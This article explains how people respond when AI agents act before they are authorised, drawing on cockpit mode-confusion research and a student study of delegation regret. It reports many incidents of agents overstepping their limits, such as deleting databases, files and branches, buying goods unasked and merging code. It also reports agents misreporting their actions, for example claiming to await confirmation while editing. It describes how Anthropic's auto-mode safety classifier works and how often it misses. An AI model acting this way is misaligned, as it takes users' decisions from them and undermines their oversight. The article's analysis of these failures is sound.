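# How people respond when an AI agent acts before it is authorised

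## What it means for an agent to act before it is authorised

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or buying things. Some of the decisions in a task are the person's to make. Authorisation is the person's agreement, given before an act, that the agent may carry it out. An agent acts before it is authorised when it carries out one of the person's decisions before the person has agreed to it.

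*Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an incident in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. According to the user who wrote it, the agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, proposed a change to a source file, asked "Shall I proceed?" and edited the file in the same turn, while the user was still reading the proposal. The agent's reasoning trace contained the words "Awaiting User Confirmation". *Gemini deletes/destroys code despite memories forbidding these actions*, by a user of the code editor Cursor, reports that an agent running on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for permission to delete a file and issued the delete command in the same batch. These are two individual complaints and don't show how often this happens.

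A language model works in turns, and within one turn it can produce both text for the person and tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding program carries out. According to an explanation that the Antigravity agent generated afterwards, the program runs a tool call as soon as the model produces it. If a turn contains both a question and a tool call to edit a file, the edit therefore starts as the question appears on the screen, and the program does not wait for an answer. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one fits what the user saw. The user asked Google's engineers to add either a hard stop whenever a tool call is queued or a rule that the turn ends at the question.

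### Five situations, and one that resembles them

One way an agent can act before it is authorised is to ask for permission and then act without waiting for an answer. There are four other ways, and they call for different remedies.

An agent may treat a question or a loose request as permission. In *Gemini 3 Pro*, a thread on Google's forum, a user who had received a plan from the agent asked whether it knew it had a browser tool for checking changes. The agent didn't answer and began to carry out the plan, stating "The user approved the fixes". Another user called this typical and advised typing "reply only, no changes". Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may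 have meant only the copies on their own machine.

An agent may also exceed a clear request. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the person asked for, whether or not it turns out useful.

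Breaking an explicit prohibition is different, because the person has already said no. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes.

Finally, an agent may act under a standing permission that the person has forgotten or never understood. The user who started the Cursor thread *Agent mode is saving file changes before I can have reviewed / Accepted* believed that changes were saved only after clicking "accept". Another user explained that agent mode writes to disk at once and that "reject" reverts the change. The program treated working in agent mode as permission to save, which the first user had not realised.

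The situations overlap. The Cursor user whose agent asked and deleted in one batch had also stored a rule forbidding any deletion without explicit permission, so the agent broke a prohibition too.

An execution error can look like an unauthorised action. Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure* describes how a user of Antigravity lost a whole drive when the agent should have cleared one project's cache folder. Wang and colleagues add that the command bypassed the recycle bin and that recovery largely failed. The user had agreed to clear the cache, and the agent made its error in carrying that out. The headline's "without permission" is right in the sense that nobody agreed to lose the drive. But if the agent had first asked whether to clear the cache, the user would have said yes and lost the drive anyway. Better asking helps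 with unauthorised decisions but does little for authorised ones that go wrong, unless the question includes the actual command and the user can understand it.

Anthropic makes much the same distinction between "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, and honest mistakes about how far an action reaches. Some cases are borderline. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but which job to cancel was still the user's decision, and the job the agent picked could have been someone else's.

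Incident counts do not show how often agents act before they are authorised. Wang and colleagues classed 261 of their 695 incidents as "boundary violation", which covers an agent crossing the limits of what the user understood they had delegated. That category is wider than acting before authorisation. It includes, for example, an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she had asked for a more professional headshot. The collection also holds only failures that somebody publicised. The definition is still useful because it depends on what the user *understood*, so a permission in the settings that the user is unaware of does not settle whether the agent crossed a boundary.

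### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) scale of automation helps describe what has gone wrong between the person and the system. They proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of people who operate undersea vehicles from a distance. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints the condensed version that most later writers use, which is paraphrased below.

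| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
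| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person |

The Antigravity user expected level 5 and got level 7, which was especially confusing because the message on the screen was worded as if for level 5. Even level 6 would have been better, since it leaves some time for a veto. Other people get less information than level 7 provides. Wang and colleagues describe a case closer to level 8 or 9, in which a user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

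Johnson and colleagues object that the scale's original table was restricted by its title to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole systems. The restriction is worth restoring for present-day agents, because in a single session an agent may read files without telling anyone, edit them and show the result, and stop for approval before each shell command. A person who has watched it stop for commands may reasonably conclude that it stops for edits too. This mistaken belief is a case of mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its operator believes it is in. Johnson and colleagues also object that level 6 is described as giving the human time to stop the computer, but the scheme contains no stop function, which is what the Antigravity user was asking for.

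### Why it can make sense to act first

Asking for permission burdens the user, which is a reason for an agent not to ask about everything. In the Cursor thread *Agent mode asking to do work a lot more*, a user complained that the agent asked for permission on almost every request, and that they had to use another request to say "Yeah, go ahead".

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out how to weigh the burden of asking the user against the harm of a mistake. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

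Take the choice between acting and doing nothing first. Let p be the probability that the person wants the act, given the evidence. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a value for the person, or utility, between 0 and 1. Write u(A,G) for acting when the person has the goal, u(A,¬G) for acting when the person does not, and u(¬A,G) and u(¬A,¬G) for doing nothing in the same two cases. The expected utilities are then:

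Acting: p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

Doing nothing: p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

Acting is worthwhile when the upper line exceeds the lower. To find where they cross, let B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), which is what the person gains from a wanted act, and C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G), which is what the person loses from an unwanted one. The two lines are equal when p · B = (1 − p) · C, and so the threshold is:

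p* = C / (B + C)

The agent should act above the threshold p* and hold back below it. The threshold is higher when an error would do more harm and lower when a delay would.

Asking is a third option with its own two utilities. It usually turns out better than an unwanted act and somewhat worse than a wanted one, because it takes up the person's time. Suppose a coding agent could make an edit, with these values:

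| | Person wants the edit | Person does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the agent cannot ask, B is 0.6 and C is 0.8, so the threshold for acting is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. An agent that puts the probability at 0.7 should therefore act. If it can ask, there are two thresholds. Asking is better than doing nothing above 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29, and acting is better than asking only above 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. At 0.7 the agent should now ask, because asking has an expected utility of 0.87 and acting has one of 0.76.

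Asking is less valuable when it delays the work, for example when the person has left the desk and a question would stall the work for an hour. If this lowers both values for asking by 0.2, the range in which asking is best shrinks to a single point, at 0.57, and at 0.7 the agent should once again act rather than ask. Irreversible actions raise the threshold for acting. If waiting loses 0.05 and an unwanted deletion loses 1, the threshold is 1 / 1.05, or about 0.95, even without the option of asking.

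Horvitz says these values depend on circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the person is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and a person in a hurry loses more from inaction, which lowers it. LookOut also let users set the thresholds themselves.

The account is informative even if today's language-model agents compute none of this. As Horvitz points out, a threshold that a designer sets by hand already implies some view of costs and benefits. The account also separates faults that look alike. An agent that mistakes a question for approval has set p too high, while one that treats a shared server as a private test machine has set C too low. The same-turn edit involved neither mistake. The agent rightly wrote the question, but the program then made the edit without waiting for the answer.

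The threshold can justify only so much, though, because it compares expected benefits, and authorisation isn't one. Even if I am 95% likely to want the eggs, it is still for me to decide whether to buy them. An agent that acts whenever p is high enough will often please people, but it will still have made decisions that were theirs to make.

### Permission prompts, standing rules and auto mode

Designers therefore put the decision to wait into the program around the model, so that the model cannot skip it by doing things in the wrong order. A permission prompt halts the agent until the person allows or denies one specific action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the product's default was then to require approval for every file write and every shell command. This is level 5, enforced by software. Under this default, a person cannot start a large task and walk away, and users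 end up approving nearly everything.

A standing rule replaces many prompts with one decision, made either by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that allows every command matching a certain pattern. Such rules can allow much more than they appear to. Permission to run anything in the programming language Python, for example, covers programs that delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the setting that skips prompts altogether. Anthropic published these figures to argue for a different system, but they suggest that many people are working under permissions they gave weeks ago for some other task.

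Rules can also fail by leaving an agent to ask for permission it has already been given. A user in the Antigravity thread *Agent command execution* had selected "Always Proceed" and listed the allowed commands, but the agent kept asking. An export of the program's internal settings showed that the list was empty. A person who relies on the settings screen can therefore think the agent has more permission than it does, or less.

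In auto mode, an automated check decides whether each action may run, instead of the person. Anthropic built its version in three tiers. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, as do actions that the user's narrower rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the person can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that first gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. Its instructions are stricter than Horvitz's threshold. It must treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.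 When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns the decision to the person.

In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of a small sample of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this loose request as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code, which is the kind of mistake it was meant to catch.

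Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and an update dated 22 October announced the same default for most Claude apps. For someone who never chose a setting, much of the work has moved from level 5 to roughly level 7. In this mode, an edit inside the project folder, like the one in the Antigravity case, would run without any check. The product displays a notice about the change, but a person who dismisses it unread is in much the same position as the Cursor user who thought "accept" came before saving.

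### What the person may do about it

Once the agent has acted, the person can respond in several ways. Alarm is shock or worry at finding that the agent has gone ahead. Acquiescence is leaving the act in place without having judged or approved it. Post-hoc authorisation, known in the law of agency as ratification, is approving the act afterwards. Negotiation is keeping the matter open by disputing what the agent did and asking for changes. It usually starts with pushback, a message or interruption in which the person corrects, rejects or halts the agent's work. Reversal is restoring the earlier state or, where that is impossible, offsetting the effects with a further action, such as sending a correction when an email cannot be unsent.

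Acquiescence and post-hoc authorisation are easy to confuse because in both cases the file stays as the agent left it. They differ in whether the person looked at the result and agreed to it, which a record of the session may not show.

One person may also go through several of these responses in a few minutes. In *Gemini CLI May Automatically Merge Your PR*, a developer recounts asking Google's command-line agent to review a pull request, expecting comments. The agent posted comments, but it also approved the request and merged it into the main branch. He "froze", then saw that the merge had done no harm because the change was minor and would have gone through anyway. He was content with the merge but still troubled that the agent had made it, and he began to think about what would have happened with a different pull request.

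## How people notice: automation surprise and mode confusion

A person can approve, dispute or undo an act only after noticing it. The Antigravity user saw the edit while still reading the agent's question, but the owner of the family photographs learned of the deletion only after the folder was gone. Researchers have studied this kind of late discovery for decades in airliner cockpits, where pilots share control with computers that can make the plane climb, turn and descend on their own. They call it automation surprise when an operator finds that an automated system has done something the operator did not expect.

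Many surprises involve modes, which are settings that determine what a system does with a given input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player, but the television goes off because the remote was in TV mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats such an error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes.

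### What surprised the pilots

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied how pilots work with the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots enter a route, or a target such as an altitude or a speed, and then select the mode that will follow the route or reach the target. Abbreviations on the instrument panel show which modes are active. In an earlier survey by the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

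To find out what these surprises were, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied described specific incidents. Because so few pilots replied, their answers are better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how often they occur.

Twenty-eight reports concerned "uncommanded" mode changes, which the system made without an instruction from the pilot at that moment. Most often the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent that was too steep to keep the airspeed within its target range. The system then switched to another mode, and the aircraft's vertical speed could change dramatically. The designers had added this change as a protection, but it surprised pilots even when it worked as intended.

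In another 38 reports, the pilots had trouble with the computer's logic for planning a descent. Air traffic control had told one crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent starting, the aircraft stayed level, even though every relevant system was engaged. By the time the pilots had worked out why, the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They started the descent, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

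Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with several unusual events, including an abandoned takeoff. During that takeoff, 13 of them (65%) did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power, was controlling thrust, so they did not disengage it. A few could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but had not used it during the takeoff. Only 4 of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he had just followed the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing.

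When air traffic control told the pilots during the approach to turn away to avoid a collision, most knew only one of several ways to disengage the approach mode, and 14 also believed that at least one ineffective method would work. When the radio signal that guides the descent failed, about half did not know how the automation would react, and many had difficulty even noticing the failure.

### Why pilots often learn from the aircraft and not the display

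Sarter and Woods trace these problems to gaps in the pilots' mental model of the automation and weak feedback about what it is doing. The mode abbreviations are in plain sight, but the feedback is weak because pilots have to look at the right moment and then work out what the abbreviations imply. Little changes for much of a flight, and pilots check the abbreviations when they expect a change rather than watching them continuously. They don't expect an uncommanded change, so they have no particular reason to look, and they may first notice that the aircraft is climbing or has failed to descend.

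Some displays make the problem worse. On one aircraft, pilots entered either a vertical speed or an angle of descent through the same window. Descending at 2,500 feet a minute is very different from descending at 2.5 degrees, but the two settings looked almost the same on the display, and pilots had to check a separate mode indication to tell them apart. Designers had also removed some older cues, such as throttle levers that moved when the computer changed the power.

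The effects of a change can appear too late for people to correct it. Sarter and Woods discuss an accident in which an aircraft came within 200 feet of its selected altitude and so entered its levelling-off phase. The pilot then selected a lower altitude, which was otherwise a routine entry but during that phase also activated a descent mode in which the engines idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover.

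In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), the journal version of this work, Sarter and Woods describe mode confusion as a drawback of flexibility. Each added mode gives the operator another way to do a task, but it also requires them to know more about the system and keep track of which mode it is in.

### Mode confusion as two state machines

Mode confusion has a simple formal description. A state machine is a set of states together with a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. Let s be the state an automated system is in, x the input, and f the system's rule:

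next s = f(s, x)

The operator's mental model is a second state machine. Its state b is the one the operator believes the system is in, and its rule g is how the operator thinks the system works:

next b = g(b, x)

Both machines start in the same state and receive the same inputs. The operator's belief stays correct as long as f and g agree on every input that comes up, even if they disagree on others. Mode confusion begins at the first step where s and b differ.

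Take an agent with two states. In the plan state it reads files and makes proposals but changes nothing. In the act state it also makes changes. The agent and its user have almost the same rules:

| Current state | Input from the user | Next state by the agent's rule | Next state in the user's mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A question or request | Plan | Plan |
| Plan | A favourable comment on the plan | **Act** | **Plan** |
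| Plan | "Go ahead" | Act | Act |
| Act | Anything except "stop" | Act | Act |

They disagree in one row only. Now suppose the user wants to shorten the sign-up form on a website:

| Step | Input | Agent's state | User's belief | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The session opens | Plan | Plan | Nothing yet |
| 1 | "How could we shorten the form?" | Plan | Plan | The agent proposes removing three fields |
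| 2 | "Sounds sensible. Do we use the phone number anywhere?" | **Act** | **Plan** | The agent answers "No" and removes the three fields |
| 3 | "What about the postal address?" | Act | Plan | The agent answers, and removes that field too |
| 4 | The user opens the form | Act | Act | The user finds four fields missing |

The agent and the user diverge at step 2, where the agent's rule counts a favourable comment as approval and the user's rule does not. The user then asks an innocent question about the postal address. In the plan state, the agent would only have answered it, but in the act state the question triggers a deletion. The user is surprised at step 4, despite having paid attention throughout and read every reply.

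The example also shows that a user can stay confused without ever being surprised, as would have happened if they had never opened the form. A clear sign on the screen at step 2 that the agent had started acting could have surprised the user two steps earlier and saved the fourth field. Preventing the divergence altogether would require the designer to change the agent's rule so that only "go ahead" leads to action, or the user to learn the existing rule.

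If the system has only a few states and inputs, anyone can find the disagreement by reading the table. For larger systems, a program can search possible input sequences for those that make the two machines disagree. This technique is called model checking, and John Rushby applied it to mode confusion in a 2002 paper.

The description must also include inputs that an automated system receives but its operator does not. In the accident with the idling engines, coming within 200 feet of the selected altitude was an input to the aircraft's computer. It changed s but not the pilot's b, so the pilot's next entry had an effect that the pilot's model did not predict. A coding agent likewise receives test results, error messages and file contents, any of which may lead it from investigating a problem to fixing it.

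Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, divides conflicts between people and automated systems into differences of observation, interpretation and action. In the example, the user and the agent see the same message but interpret it differently. Wen assumes that any such difference will show up in what is observed at the next time step. That may be reasonable in industrial process control, Wen's main subject, where sensors measure the process continually. But someone reading an agent's answers may not see that a file has changed until they open it.

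### How often surprises happen and who discovers them

Simulator studies can't show how often automation surprises pilots in ordinary flying, so de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*. They estimated an average of about three surprises per pilot per year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed had put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, when flight modes were more complex, and in duty periods of over eight hours.

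De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used answers from the same survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had attributed it to complacency, in which an operator who trusts the automation too much checks it less, and less still the longer nothing goes wrong. Amy Rankin and colleagues had attributed it to ordinary sense-making, in which operators continuously try to fit what they observe to what they expect. An operator can pay attention and still overlook a cue that doesn't fit, until the mismatch grows so large that the operator has to rethink the situation.

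If operators are complacent, the remedy is to make them more vigilant. But if they are making reasonable sense of a confusing system, it is more useful to make the system easier to understand and to prepare them for ambiguous situations.

De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each explanation and compared them with what the pilots reported about their most recent surprise:

| | Complacency predicts | Sense-making predicts | Pilots' answers |
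|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the automation afterwards | A considerable fall | Not necessarily a fall | Unchanged for 59% of 180 pilots |
| Who discovers the surprise | An alerting system or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot in 89% of 176 cases, an alerting system in 7%, a colleague in 5% |
| Main cause | Too much trust and too little awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | Most often "system malfunction", at 63% |

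They concluded that sense-making fits better on all three counts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" People usually say this when they have just noticed something themselves, so the wording favours surprises that pilots discovered on their own. Pilots also couldn't report mode changes that nobody noticed. The 89% figure therefore doesn't mean that pilots detect 89% of unexpected acts.

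The result on trust is also hard to interpret. According to De Boer and Dekker, Parasuraman and Manzey held that a single bad experience *may* reduce trust considerably, which leaves room for many cases in which it does not. Some surprises also give no reason for distrust. One pilot had programmed a new approach while already on the approach, and the aircraft could turn back towards its starting point. The pilot wrote that it was clear why this happened, "but a fraction of a second you are still surprised".

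When pilots gave "system malfunction" as a cause, De Boer and Dekker interpret this as a lack of understanding, because certified aircraft systems rarely malfunction. This is plausible, but the pilots did not say so. The percentages are also difficult to compare. Pilots could name several causes, and they gave 315 for 180 surprises. The paper reports that 38 of these were too much trust, and gives this as 12%, which is a share of the causes. As a share of the surprises, it is 21%. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of the surprises, because 63% of 315 is 198, which is more than the number of surprises. Pilots therefore cited too much trust more often, relative to malfunctions, than the published percentages suggest.

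The survey does support the more modest conclusion that surprise doesn't require complacency. Telling the user with the sign-up form to pay more attention, for example, would not have helped. In other cases complacency is the better explanation. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road.

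### The Nagoya accident

A surprise is most dangerous when the crew notice the effect but misjudge its cause, because their response may then make things worse. This happened on China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R that crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994).

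According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing. The lever put the flight guidance into go-around mode and increased the thrust, and the aircraft rose above its intended path. The aircraft was descending through 1,000 feet when he triggered the lever, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

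The crew then engaged the autopilots with go-around mode still active, so the autopilots were set to climb while the crew wanted to descend and land. On the captain's instructions, the first officer pushed the control wheel forward and kept pushing although it resisted strongly.

This made matters worse because the autopilot could counteract the control wheel. Two sets of surfaces on the tail control whether the nose points up or down. The wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps. The autopilot could also move the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of them. In this aircraft, pushing against the autopilot in go-around mode did not disconnect it. As the first officer pushed to bring the nose down, the autopilot compensated by moving the stabiliser the other way, until the stabiliser reached its full nose-up position.

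The crew continued the approach without realising this. As the angle between the wings and the oncoming air increased, an automatic protection came on and pitched the nose up further. The captain, who had by then taken the controls, decided to abandon the landing. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost lift and crashed.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve contributing factors. The captain and first officer had not sufficiently understood the mode change or what would happen if they overrode the autopilot, and the manufacturer's manual was unclear about the automatic flight system. No warning alerted them directly to the stabiliser's position. The crew also coordinated poorly, and the captain took over late. Airbus had already issued a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet,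 but it had classed the change as recommended, not mandatory, and this aircraft didn't have it.

The Commission recommended better training, but said routine training could prepare a crew only so well for such a situation, since people think less well under severe stress. It also asked for a review of the automatic system's functions, mode displays and warnings. The NTSB recommended a noticeable alert whenever the stabiliser was moving, whatever had commanded it. Such an alert would help even a crew that was wrong about the mode, because they would not need to infer the movement from it.

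### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

The cockpit research applies best when an agent changes what it is doing without a clear sign. An agent can read, propose and edit in a single reply, and the user may learn of the edit only from its effects. Wang and colleagues found 38 incidents in which users could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or was about to do. In one, Amazon's Alexa recorded a private conversation between a woman in Portland and her husband and sent it to one of his employees. The couple found out when the employee told them. No pilot in the Dutch survey had learned of a surprise from air traffic control, but when an agent's action reaches other people, they may know of it before the user does.

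Wang and colleagues also counted 152 incidents in which an error went unnoticed before it affected later actions or other people. Most were faulty outputs, such as invented references in a report, rather than unauthorised actions, but they show that an error can go unnoticed because the result looks normal. For example, the app-building agent Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the fault.

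The Nagoya sequence could also recur on a small scale. A user who finds an unwanted edit may restore the old text by hand while the agent is still working. If the agent treats the restored text as a mistake, the agent will change it again, and the two will keep undoing each other's changes until the user stops the agent or tells it what they want.

Cockpit automation, however, has a fixed set of modes. The rules for moving between them may be complicated, but they are the same on every flight, and a patient pilot can learn them. An agent product may have a few named settings, such as auto mode, but within a setting the agent has to judge from the wording of a message whether it may act. A language model can also respond differently to the same message on different occasions, so the user faces something closer to a set of probabilities than a rule with one outcome.

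Occasional lapses make it harder for users to learn from experience whether an agent always waits for authorisation. Suppose an agent waits for an answer to its question 95% of the time, independently each time. The chance that it waits 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. More than a third of users would therefore see it wait after each of its first 20 questions, and could reasonably conclude that it always waits. That mental model would be wrong, and closer attention to those 20 cases would not have corrected it.

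Pilots are also trained operators, and this is Wang and colleagues' main reservation about applying this research to ordinary people who delegate open-ended tasks in everyday language. The pilots in the Dutch survey had a median of 7,500 flying hours and were still surprised about three times a year. Most people who use agents have had no comparable training, and the product's default settings may change from one week to the next. They also usually have no equivalent of a second pilot, and they may not be watching at all. Turning the pilots' figures into an estimate for agents would be rash, but there is little reason to expect untrained users to do better at noticing.

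Users of agents are better off than aircrew in one respect, because most office work can wait while they work out what is wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. But this helps only if they notice before the agent has finished acting. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent in the editor Cursor that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds.

The biggest difference is that an agent describes its own actions in words. A cockpit display can be hard to read, but the letters on it normally reflect the mode the computer is in. The language model generates the agent's description, which may not match what the agent has done. The Antigravity agent, for example, described itself as waiting in the same turn as it made the edit. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. Coding agents also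 sometimes report completed work inaccurately. A false description can be worse than a missing one, because a user who has read that the agent is waiting has no reason to check.

Being able to talk to an agent can also help. Wiener summed up pilots' most common questions about automation as what it is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Users can ask an agent these questions directly, which pilots could not do with the flight computer. Some pilots in the simulator study tried to treat the computer almost as a colleague. They entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, assumed that this made their intention clear, and were surprised when the aircraft did nothing. An agent would often understand such an incomplete instruction, but the same readiness to infer what someone wants can lead it to act on a remark that was not meant as an instruction.

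An agent's answers are therefore most useful alongside a record independent of the agent's own account. Sarter and Woods suggested displaying a history of operators' instructions and the system's actions, and using signals such as sounds for mode changes that a busy operator might not see. For a coding agent, the surrounding program can list each tool call as it runs and show which lines of which files have changed. The user with the sign-up form could then have seen, next to the agent's "No" about the phone number, that the agent had just edited the form.

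## Alarm and regret when the agent has already acted

People can stay alarmed after they find that an agent's work is good. The developer whose agent merged a pull request was still worried after he saw that the merge had done no harm, which suggests that people don't object only to bad results.

One explanation is that people judge the quality of the result separately from whether the agent stayed within what they had authorised. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence*, a theoretical review, calls the second judgement "delegation fidelity". An agent that writes an excellent email but sends it before the user approves it would do well on quality but badly on fidelity.

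### Twenty students and an email to a professor

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this kind of reaction "delegation regret", meaning discomfort that an agent acted without separate approval, even though the person judges its work good. They observed 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent.

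Each student did the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. They had OpenClaw find a tuition deadline in a folder, draft and send an email asking a professor for clarification, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated seven things from 1 to 5: the agent's success, their trust in it, how much supervision it needed, its usefulness, how well they had understood what it would do, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how much they wanted to check the result themselves. They also wrote down what was most confusing or risky about the task.

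OpenClaw sent the email without first showing it to the student. These are the average ratings for success, trust and the wish for approval:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

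The email task had the lowest trust and by far the strongest wish for approval. The submission check, which the researchers had designed to have the highest stakes, scored much like the low-stakes tasks. Trust and the wish for approval both differed significantly between tasks (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001 in a Friedman test, which compares several ratings from the same people). Compared directly, the email and the submission check also differed significantly, with large effects, in trust (p = 0.005, r = 0.64) and the wish for approval (p < 0.001, r = 0.77). The tasks did not differ significantly in the need for supervision, the wish to check the result or the students' understanding of what the agent would do.

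The students' written answers support this. The researchers labelled the answers by theme, marking all 20 about the email "sent-without-asking" and 18 of them "wanted-preview". One student thought it might be risky to have the agent send an email unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". Another found it "scary" that the agent sent emails and changed files without permission.

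Some students had a similar but milder reaction in the schedule task. OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file in the student's folder, and 8 of the 20 answers received the code "surprised-by-file-write". One student complained that the agent had created the file and "failed to mention" it.

Eighteen of the 20 students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 also considered it more capable, and none ruled out using it. The most requested safeguard was a better preview before the agent acts, which 15 students asked for.

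Pochampally and colleagues distinguish delegation regret from trust violations and automation surprise. In a trust violation, the system's output is wrong or harmful, and the remedy is better output. The remedy for automation surprise is behaviour that is easier to understand. In delegation regret, the person understands what the agent did and accepts that it did it well, but wishes it had asked first. The person needs a preview and a chance to say no; neither better output nor a clearer explanation afterwards would help.

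### Had the students authorised the email?

The main difficulty is that the task was to draft *and send* an email, so a student who passed this on to OpenClaw had arguably authorised it to send the message. One student acknowledged this ("Even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written") but still wanted a safeguard that would hold the email for review.

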